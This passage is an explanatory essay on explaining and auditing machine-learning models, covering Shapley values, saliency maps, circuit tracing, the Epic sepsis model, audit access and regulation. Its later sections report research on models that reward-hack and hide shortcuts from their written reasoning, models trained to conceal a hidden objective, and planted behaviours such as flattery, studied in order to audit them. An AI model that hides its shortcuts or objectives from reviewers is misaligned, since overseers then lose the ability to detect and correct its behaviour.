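A patient has both factors, so both models give a risk of 0.8. For simplicity, "unknown" here means that the factor is absent. The two possible orders are A before B and B before A. In Model 1, A adds 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 if it comes first and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. B adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. In Model 2, A adds 0.4 and B adds 0.3 in either order.

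The explanation is the same for both models: 0.4 for the fever and 0.3 for the blood pressure, on top of a starting risk of 0.1. But in Model 1 the two factors interact, so each raises the risk much more when the other is present, while Model 2 simply adds their effects. If the doctor brings the fever down, the predicted risk falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in Model 1 and to 0.4 in Model 2. She cannot tell from the explanation which drop to expect, and for Model 1 the fever's share of 0.4 understates the actual drop of 0.6.

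Other models have the same Shapley values, because with the top and bottom rows fixed, those values depend only on the difference between the two middle rows. A model that gave 0.7 for A alone and 0.6 for B alone would also get 0.4 and 0.3, but in that model removing the fever would lower the risk by only 0.2.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a result among a model's inputs that has three reasonable properties: the shares add up to the result, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input matter more. The proof does not show that such a division is what a doctor needs. The Shapley values for the two models above have all three properties but do not answer the doctor's question.

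The uniqueness of Shapley values also depends on how the program treats an unknown input. A model that takes temperature as an input cannot run without it, so the program usually substitutes temperatures from other patients and averages the results. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several ways of treating an input as unknown, which produce different Shapley values for the same result.

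The choice of comparison patients affects the explanation even for the toy rule, whose trace was 11 + 9 + 12, with 9 points from pulse. If pulse contributes an average of 3 points in the comparison group, its Shapley value is 9 − 3 = 6. If the comparison group comes from a ward where the average is 7 points, the value is 2. Because the value changes even when the model and the patient stay the same, a doctor can't interpret it without knowing which patients were in the comparison group.

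A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion sets S, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of those sets or use shortcuts designed for one type of model.

### Maps that ignored the model

For images, an explanation is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that seem to have mattered. In 2018 there were many ways to make such maps, and researchers often judged them by whether they looked sensible.

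In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed its saliency maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the network learned should change. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise the answers, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

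Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Plain gradients measure how much the result changes when a pixel changes slightly, and GradCAM applies a similar idea to a late layer of the network. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. Some other methods had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of the bird in the picture after randomisation, although the signs of the numbers behind the maps had changed.

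The methods that failed the sanity checks could produce a convincing outline of a bird without explaining why the network answered "bird". *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome of these checks depends on the images used. In images built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided BackProp highlighted the correct object and passed. This weakens the case against Guided BackProp, but it doesn't justify judging a map by its appearance. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them.

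### When explanations disagree

Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same result. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 of them had often encountered such conflicts. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal, one in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against it. In a separate online study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

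*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME in credit scoring. Eight inputs appeared in both methods' top ten, but in different orders. The input LIME ranked highest, whether the borrower owned a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being faulty. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods measure the same quantity, use the same comparison group and alter inputs in the same way. In Model 1, removing the fever lowers the risk by 0.6, while the fever's Shapley value is 0.4. Both numbers are correct, because the first is the effect of a single change and the second is an average over the orders in which features can be added. A screen labelled "contribution of fever" could show either number, so the label is ambiguous.

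### What an attribution can rule out

SHAP and LIME both give every input a number, called its attribution. For a large group of methods, including SHAP, it is unsafe to take a positive attribution for pulse as a sign that a faster pulse would raise the risk, although people naturally read it that way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

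Attributions that add up to the difference between a model's output and the average output don't show whether increasing an input would raise or lower the output. Suppose a model estimates risk from pulse alone, and a patient's risk is 0.3 while the average in the comparison group is 0.1. Pulse is the only input, so its attribution is the whole difference, 0.2. The attribution is the same whether risk is still rising with pulse at this patient's value or has already peaked and is falling.

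The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers every method that is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference from the average, and linear, meaning that in a model that adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether risk rises or falls with pulse near this patient. Under the theorem, their lowest chance of being right among all models where risk rises, plus their lowest chance among all models where it falls, is at most 1. Tossing a coin also gives a sum of 1, since it is right half the time in both cases.

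The proof requires a family of models flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and another way further off. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, unlike linear models. The result concerns the worst case, so it leaves open whether the networks people actually train avoid the problem.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at typical cases. For one family of very simple formulas, they proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the result, and if the result depended on the input at all. SHAP and a related method called Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good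 as guessing.

An alternative to attribution is to run the model on changed inputs. If the doctor wants to know whether the predicted risk would fall at a pulse of 90, the program can run the model with that pulse. Running it for every pulse from 60 to 140 gives a curve that shows whether the predicted risk rises as the pulse increases. This answers one well-defined question correctly, whereas an attribution vaguely suggests answers to several. The curve describes only the model, and the patient's real risk might not follow it.

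*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if, given what the user already knows about the model, it rules out some of the ways the model might treat other cases. For decision trees of unlimited size, SHAP values are uninformative, because any SHAP explanation is compatible with every possible behaviour on other cases. If the user knows that the tree is shallow, the same values become informative. Similarly, gradients are uninformative for smooth functions in general but informative for functions known to change slowly.

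Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful explanations of this type for every case only if the model is already simple. That is awkward for suppliers, since people want added explanations mostly for models that are not simple. It also suggests that a supplier could provide evidence about how abruptly the model's results can change along with the explanation. Günther and colleagues also note that people can manipulate these explanations to mislead whoever receives them.

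Another remedy is to give numbers to groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one number per input can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and that numbers for groups can succeed. For Model 1, such an explanation would give 0.2 for the fever, 0.1 for the blood pressure and another 0.4 for having both. For Model 2, it would give 0.4, 0.3 and nothing extra, so the doctor could tell the models apart. But a model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs, and the explanation soon becomes as hard to read as the model.

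### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

If an explanation really describes how a model uses its inputs, people should be able to use it to predict the model's results. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turned this into a test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They averaged the attributions from many cases into one curve per input, then made predictions for new cases by adding up the values read from each curve. They did this on 13 real datasets with four types of opaque model.

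With SHAP's curves, the rebuilt predictor reproduced about 80% of the variation in the opaque models' predictions. With LIME's, it reproduced 54%, partly because LIME's curves were too flat. When the researchers rescaled the curves to fit, it reproduced 82% with SHAP and 76% with LIME, so the explanations carried a good deal of information about the models. Shuffling the values along each curve made the rebuilt predictor's predictions worse than guessing the average, as expected if the test measures the information in the explanations.

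They also compared the rebuilt predictors with the true outcomes, on the datasets where the outcome was yes or no.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained directly on the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The predictor rebuilt from SHAP came close to the additive model but did not beat it. The opaque models predicted slightly better, and Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap, from 0.900 to 0.917, to interactions between inputs. Explanations that give each input its own separate effect, as these do, cannot convey interactions.

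If the hospital's doctors will only read a list of separate contributions, an additive model would give them a list that is exactly right, but with an AUC 0.017 lower on these datasets. The opaque model would keep the higher AUC, but its list would be approximate, and the doctors couldn't tell which patients it was wrong about. However, the test averages SHAP's values into curves, so it discards any information specific to a single patient. It also measures what a formula can extract from an explanation, which may differ from what a doctor can.

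Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations on purpose to test whether the usual quality measures would score them lower. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few inputs rated the damaged versions above the originals. A short list may be easier to read for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Whether an approximation is good enough

Rudin, who wants people to use interpretable models for serious decisions, objects to these explanations on principle. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. So a simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't fully trust the explanation or the model.

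Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that post-hoc explanations can be useful to science even though they are approximate. Scientists routinely learn from simplified models. Oh proposes "bounded factivity", under which an explanation may contain simplifications as long as people know roughly where it departs from the truth. He also argues that understanding is "mediated", meaning that researchers use an explanation to form a hypothesis and then test it, rather than reading a fact about nature directly from the explanation.

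His example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of pancreas tissue and used several explanation methods to see what the models relied on. The explanations highlighted the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. The researchers then measured that distance and, after allowing for age, sex and body mass, found that islets were closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. The best model also relied on nerve tissue and on cells other than beta cells, the insulin-producing cells that research on the disease usually focuses on.

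This is a good argument for using explanations in research because, as with the knot theorem, separate evidence supports the finding. It does not apply to the doctor at midnight, who has nothing to check the explanation against and must either act on it or ignore it. Oh also limits his argument to models that researchers can freely examine, and admits that he relies on one case study and cannot yet measure how far an explanation may depart from the truth.

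He also replies to Rudin that an interpretable model is itself an approximation, since it simplifies the world just as an explanation simplifies a model. That is true, but adding an explanation to a model adds a second source of error. The pneumonia researchers' logistic regression was wrong about asthma, and anyone who read it could see exactly what it would do with an asthmatic patient. With an opaque model and an added explanation, the model may be wrong about asthma and the explanation may be wrong about the model, so a doctor who sees something odd cannot tell which is wrong.

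### Written reasoning

A language model writes text one word, or part of a word, at a time, using everything it has written so far as input. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps look like a trace. Unlike the explanations above, the steps come before the answer and become input for it, so they can influence the result.

A reader who checks a model's written steps may accept the conclusion, as mathematicians did with the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, but tracing also requires that those steps be the ones that produced the answer. A model does many calculations for every word, and its written steps may omit some that affected the answer.

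A model's written reasoning can differ from its behaviour. During training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that lets it earn a high grade without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Developers penalise such shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

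The model kept taking shortcuts. Solutions with the marks of a shortcut became 26% more common during the run, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a similar run without the mistake, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. It was a small run, and no released model came out of it. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

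At the start of the run, before the penalty had had time to change anything, 11.2% of shortcuts, or about one in nine, already went unmentioned in the reasoning. Even at the end, nearly two thirds of them still appeared there. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore worthwhile because it will often reveal misbehaviour, but a reader who finds no shortcut in the text cannot conclude that the model took none.

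Written reasoning may also come to show less of a model's computation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI would use "recurrent depth" in its Astra model. A model of this kind can pass its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, and the computation in those passes does not appear in the text.

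### Circuit tracing

In circuit tracing, researchers try to identify the internal features that were active while a language model processed a particular text, and to map how those features influenced one another and the answer. Unlike LIME and SHAP, circuit tracing is meant to recover the steps the model took to produce the answer.

A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a substitute, called a transcoder, for certain parts of the model. A transcoder learns to turn the same inputs into nearly the same outputs as the part it replaces, but uses a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas".

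*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers get from features to a map. They run the model on one text and freeze certain quantities at the values they took, including the on-off pattern of the units and the model's attention, which controls how information moves between words. With these frozen, the rest is linear, for the same reason that the small network earlier had one linear formula for each on-off pattern. The influence of one feature on another is then

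influence = activity of the source feature × weight of the connection

If the "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to another feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature. The researchers calculate all these contributions, delete the negligible ones, and have experts interpret the remaining map.

The best-known findings come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. One of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". On the paper's map, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which, together with features for the idea of a capital, activated features that promote the word "Austin". Another path led directly from Dallas to Austin, skipping Texas.

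A map like this could be plausible but wrong, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar sentence, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result is much stronger evidence for the map than plausibility alone, because the map predicted how the swap would change the model's answer.

The same work shows that a model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it produced that answer. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to do the sum but did not match the steps on the map.

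Lindsey and colleagues report that their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Even a successful map shows only part of what happened, and it describes a model with substitute parts. In a companion paper, Ameisen and colleagues found that a model rebuilt with their transcoders chose the same next word as the original about half the time. For each text, they therefore add corrections that make the two agree, but nobody has interpreted the calculations these corrections stand for.

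In 2026, researchers extended the method to other types of models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies it to models that take pictures and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to a model that generates images. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides free software for training transcoders and drawing the maps, so people outside the large companies can use the method on any model whose weights they have.

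*DifFRACT* notes that its maps hold for only one prompt at a time, because the attention is frozen at the values it took for that prompt. The maps show what the model did with the information that attention moved, but not why attention moved it. Creel's objection to single paths applies here too, since the map for Dallas does not show how the model would handle a question about Chicago. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers said that understanding the map for a text of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, which is practical for a scientist studying a puzzling result but not for a doctor making an urgent decision.

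## Checking a model that someone else built

Circuit tracing requires a model's weights, which a hospital that buys a risk model may never get. The hospital gets risk scores, some documents and a contract.

The people who built the model can often manage without tracing a result. They chose the training records, so they know which patients they left out and what a blank means. If a prediction looks odd, they can ask the colleague who prepared the data, which the hospital can't do. A buyer of the pneumonia model who didn't know about the zeros in the heart-rate records could mistake the strange curve for a medical finding.

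The patients a model was trained on may also differ from the hospital's own. Suppose a model catches 60% of the patients who will develop a condition and wrongly flags 17% of the rest. If 4.1% of patients develop the condition, about 13% of the flagged patients are real cases. If only 1.8% do, that falls to 6%, so staff who trusted the supplier's 13% would face more than twice as many false alarms per real case as they expected. Differences in how patients are treated can do more harm. A model that scored asthma as protective would be dangerously wrong at a hospital that kept asthmatic patients with pneumonia on an ordinary ward.

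The hospital can instead compare predictions with outcomes, as defenders of reliability recommend, but this takes months and has to start again whenever the supplier changes the model. Someone who can trace how the model produced its results may notice much sooner that it depends on something that isn't true locally.

### Four levels of access

How much a buyer can find out about a model depends on what access the supplier gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines "black-box access" as the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets an auditor examine the weights, follow the calculations inside the model and retrain it. "Outside-the-box access" covers information about how the developers made and deployed the system, including documents, code and training data.

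The table lists documents separately from training data because a supplier may provide one and refuse the other. Each column assumes that the buyer has only that kind of access.

| Question | Outputs only | Documentation | Weights | Training data and process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well does the model predict for our patients? | Yes, once the outcomes are known | Only for the supplier's test patients | Yes, by running it on our records | No |
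| How did it reach this result? | No, only how the result changes with the inputs | Only if the documents give the whole formula | Yes for a small model, partly for a large one | No |
| Whose records did the supplier train it on? | No | As far as the supplier says | No | Yes |
| Why did it learn a strange pattern? | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Often |
| What would it do in a new situation? | Only by trying it | Only the limits the supplier lists | Sometimes | Hints at most |
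| Does it have a hidden fault? | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The columns are not successive levels. For example, inspecting the weights of the pneumonia networks might have confirmed the asthma pattern but would not have explained it.

Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who sees only outputs can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but cannot try enough inputs to rule out faults. For example, 3,000 randomly chosen tests have about a 5% chance of missing a fault that affects one patient in 1,000, and a 97% chance of missing one that affects one in 100,000.

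An auditor who has the weights can search more efficiently, because she can calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to an input would push the model towards a mistake. Casper and colleagues point out that many attacks on closed models are white-box attacks that someone first developed on an open model.

Tests of outputs can also mislead. If a supplier adds a filter that blocks bad answers, an outsider sees only what the filter lets through and cannot tell whether the underlying model is sound. A supplier that knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to those cases and leave the fault in place. Developers train language models not to give harmful answers, but a little more training on a few harmful examples can undo this. An auditor who cannot retrain the model cannot check how easily its training can be undone.

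Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model flatters users by adjusting its answers to their politics. If she sees only the model's outputs, all she can do is collect conversations and look for signs of flattery. Access to the model's internal activity also lets her test whether a second program can use it to tell if the user is liberal or conservative. If the program can't, she has better evidence that the model won't flatter users in this way, although another program might still find what this one missed.

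The case for testing outputs is also strong. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that such tests accurately reflect how the system would behave in practice, whereas an interpretation of a model's weights may be wrong. The same test works on a scorecard and a neural network, so a hospital can use it to compare suppliers. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and does not settle when auditors need more. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since output testing can be necessary without being sufficient.

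Casper and colleagues also criticise as unsubstantiated Google's 2021 claim to EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Google was partly right, because the code that trains a model reveals little about what the model learned, but this reasoning does not apply to weights or training data.

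### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model on data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

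*External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63.

With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of those cases, and only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time.

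The Michigan researchers needed only scores, outcomes and enough patients to discover all of this, not the formula. The study is therefore good evidence for testing outputs, but it appeared three years after the model's release.

Tracing could have revealed one weakness earlier. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises after a doctor orders them partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion. A pharmacist who read the list of inputs might have spotted this problem in minutes, but could not have predicted from the list that the model's AUC at Michigan would be 0.63.

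Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the antibiotics may partly explain the first version's poor results. They also suggest that Epic judged the model against labels that did not follow clinical criteria, and that the model did not carry over well to other hospitals. Outside tests of the first version, cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, produced AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

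In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. The last row of the table applies if each hospital sets the alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
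| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 did better at every site, and Epic's own figures for it were fair. Epic's original figures for version 1 may also have been accurate for the hospitals where Epic tested it, since version 1 reached 0.84 at one site. But version 2 uses boosted trees, which are much harder to trace, so a hospital that insisted on a readable formula would have had to keep version 1 or find another model.

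A buyer cannot assume that the same alert threshold will suit every hospital. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and the AUCs do not cover them. A doctor could learn about this limit from Epic's documentation, but not from a score.

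The 2026 study has weaknesses too. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so alerts that prompted those orders could have made the model look more accurate than it was. The study found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how well it works without adjustment. It also didn't test whether the alerts saved lives.

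By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Deliberately hidden faults are a harder test for outside checkers than unplanned ones like the sepsis model's. Marks and colleagues (2025) set up such a test at Anthropic in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*.

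Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. Researchers trained a language model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams that did not know the model's objective tried to discover it.

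The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. This supports Casper and colleagues, but the sample is small, and the fourth team lacked both weights and data, so its failure doesn't show which of them it needed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, concludes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. Those data included documents describing the flaws the model exploited, and an auditor of a commercial model may find nothing so obvious.

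Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from one whose weights anyone can download. Simple methods that used only its outputs failed, even when an automated questioner already knew the secret objective. Inside the model, the researchers found a feature that activated when the model exploited a flaw, for instance by adding a country's population in brackets. They could not say whether a team that did not know the objective would have recognised the feature's meaning.

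*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a way to turn a model's internal activity into readable text. The method trains two copies of the model, one to describe a snapshot of the activity in words and the other to rebuild the snapshot from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain.

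The descriptions can help an auditor decide where to look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which questions had been translated into English but their answers had been left in the original language. The researchers needed access to the model's weights to form the hypothesis and to its training data to confirm it.

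Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to an AI agent and had it investigate the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. Without the training data, the agent found the cause in 12% of its attempts, while agents with older tools almost never did, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. The weights therefore contained enough information to reveal the objective. The tool's descriptions can include false details, such as naming a king whom the text never mentioned.

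The largest comparison of auditing tools gives a less favourable picture of examining a model's internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering everyone or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

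The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It used a second AI system to write many openings, which the audited model continued as raw text, outside the usual chat format. A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered model's answers described faults it didn't have. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

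These results show that an extra tool can waste an investigator's time. They do not show that an auditor is better off without weights, since anyone who has them can also use every black-box tool. The results also depend on how good the tool is. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), an improved version of the honesty tool found the behaviour in 83% to 91% of attempts on two groups of AuditBench models, compared with 42% to 44% without it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a method that retrains part of a model worked on all seven AuditBench models the researchers tested. They had screened 13 and kept only those that clearly showed the intended behaviour.

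*Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours will work as well on those that arise naturally. Planted behaviours may be easier to find because the extra training that creates them changes the model in a narrow and recognisable way. Even full access to a model's weights cannot guarantee that an auditor will find a planted fault.

### Why suppliers withhold information

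Suppliers who withhold information about a model most often cite trade secrets. A competitor who obtained the weights could copy an expensive model for almost nothing. But trade secrecy is a weak reason for withholding the ages and illnesses of the training patients, or the results of the supplier's own tests, because nobody could rebuild the model from them. Secrecy also doesn't always protect something valuable, since the secret COMPAS score predicted no better than a formula with two inputs.

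Security is a better reason for withholding some models than others. Someone with a language model's weights can search efficiently for prompts that make it misbehave, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. A patient has little reason to attack a hospital's risk model, and would find it hard to fake a blood pressure reading.

Suppliers also cite privacy. An attacker can sometimes recover information about the people in the training records from a model's weights, as Google's researchers argued in the dispute over breast-cancer screening. But a hospital doesn't need individual records to find out whether the training patients resembled its own. It could answer most of its questions with totals by age, sex and diagnosis.

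All these reasons are stronger against publishing a model than against showing it to a trusted auditor. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give an auditor access. She could send analyses to the supplier's computers, which would run them on the real model without letting anyone copy the weights. She could develop the analyses on a mock version first. Or she could work in a secure room at the company, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already handle confidential information under contracts and legal duties.

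Casper and colleagues think such safeguards could make the risk of leaks comparable to the risk from the supplier's own employees, who sometimes leave to work for competitors. They acknowledge that remote access is hard to design, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some of the numbers she might ask for. They suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

A trusted auditor can give the doctor a reason to trust the model in general, but the doctor still cannot find out that tonight's estimate of 32% depends on a reading from a loose blood pressure cuff.

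### What three rules ask of the user

US bank supervisors have long dealt with models whose formulas banks cannot see. In its guidance, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011) says that banks should require suppliers to explain a product's design and intended use, provide test results and state its limitations. It also says that a bank should find out what data the supplier used to develop the model and whether they represent the bank's own situation, keep checking the model's results against the bank's own outcomes, and plan for the supplier going out of business.

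If the supplier withholds the code, the bank may have to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the results respond, and on comparing the model with others. The guidance warns that agreement between models can be falsely reassuring, as it could be for the cosmologists who compared two programs. It also suggests that banks record every case in which staff overrule the model, a practice that would suit a hospital well. If overruling the model consistently improves the results, it probably needs revision.

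Three agencies replaced this text on April 17, 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, accepts that banks might not receive a supplier's code, data or methods. It still calls it sound practice to understand the model's design, development data and performance. But it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

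American law on medical software comes closer to requiring tracing. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device. One condition is that the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that does not meet this condition is still legal, but its supplier may have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices.

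The doctor could review the toy rule's sum, 11 + 9 + 12, as the basis for its result. A list of SHAP values beside a neural network's result would look similar, but she might not be able to tell from it how the risk would change if her patient's blood pressure rose. Even seeing the actual basis for a result may not help her much, as the apartment experiments suggest.

Under Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, suppliers of systems classed as high-risk must make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must also provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and where appropriate its training data. An organisation can correctly interpret a 32% risk to mean that about 32 in 100 such patients will need intensive care, even if no one can trace how the model produced that figure.

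Article 13 was due to apply to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, from August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone this to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

| Rule | What the user should be able to do | Must the user be able to trace a result? |
|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, 2011 | Judge whether the model suits the bank, and validate the bank's own use of it | No, the bank can use tests and comparisons instead |
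| US bank guidance, 2026 | Understand the model's design, data and performance, and monitor it | No |
| US medical-software test | Review the basis of a recommendation independently | Nearly, unless the supplier accepts regulation as a device |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Interpret the output and use it appropriately | No |

Most of the checking falls to the organisation under the bank guidance and to the individual user under the medical test. A hospital could sensibly draw on both, because its statisticians have time to test a model on local records before anyone uses it, and only its doctors can compare a result with the patient in front of them.

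### Independent assessment of leading models in late 2026

The 2026 bank guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. There is also no settled standard for outside checks on the most capable of these systems. Krywko's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes a field whose rules are still being written while companies and governments ask more of it.

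On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify that the companies were slowing the development of more capable models. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. This would go well beyond the black-box access that Casper and colleagues found was usual at the start of 2024.

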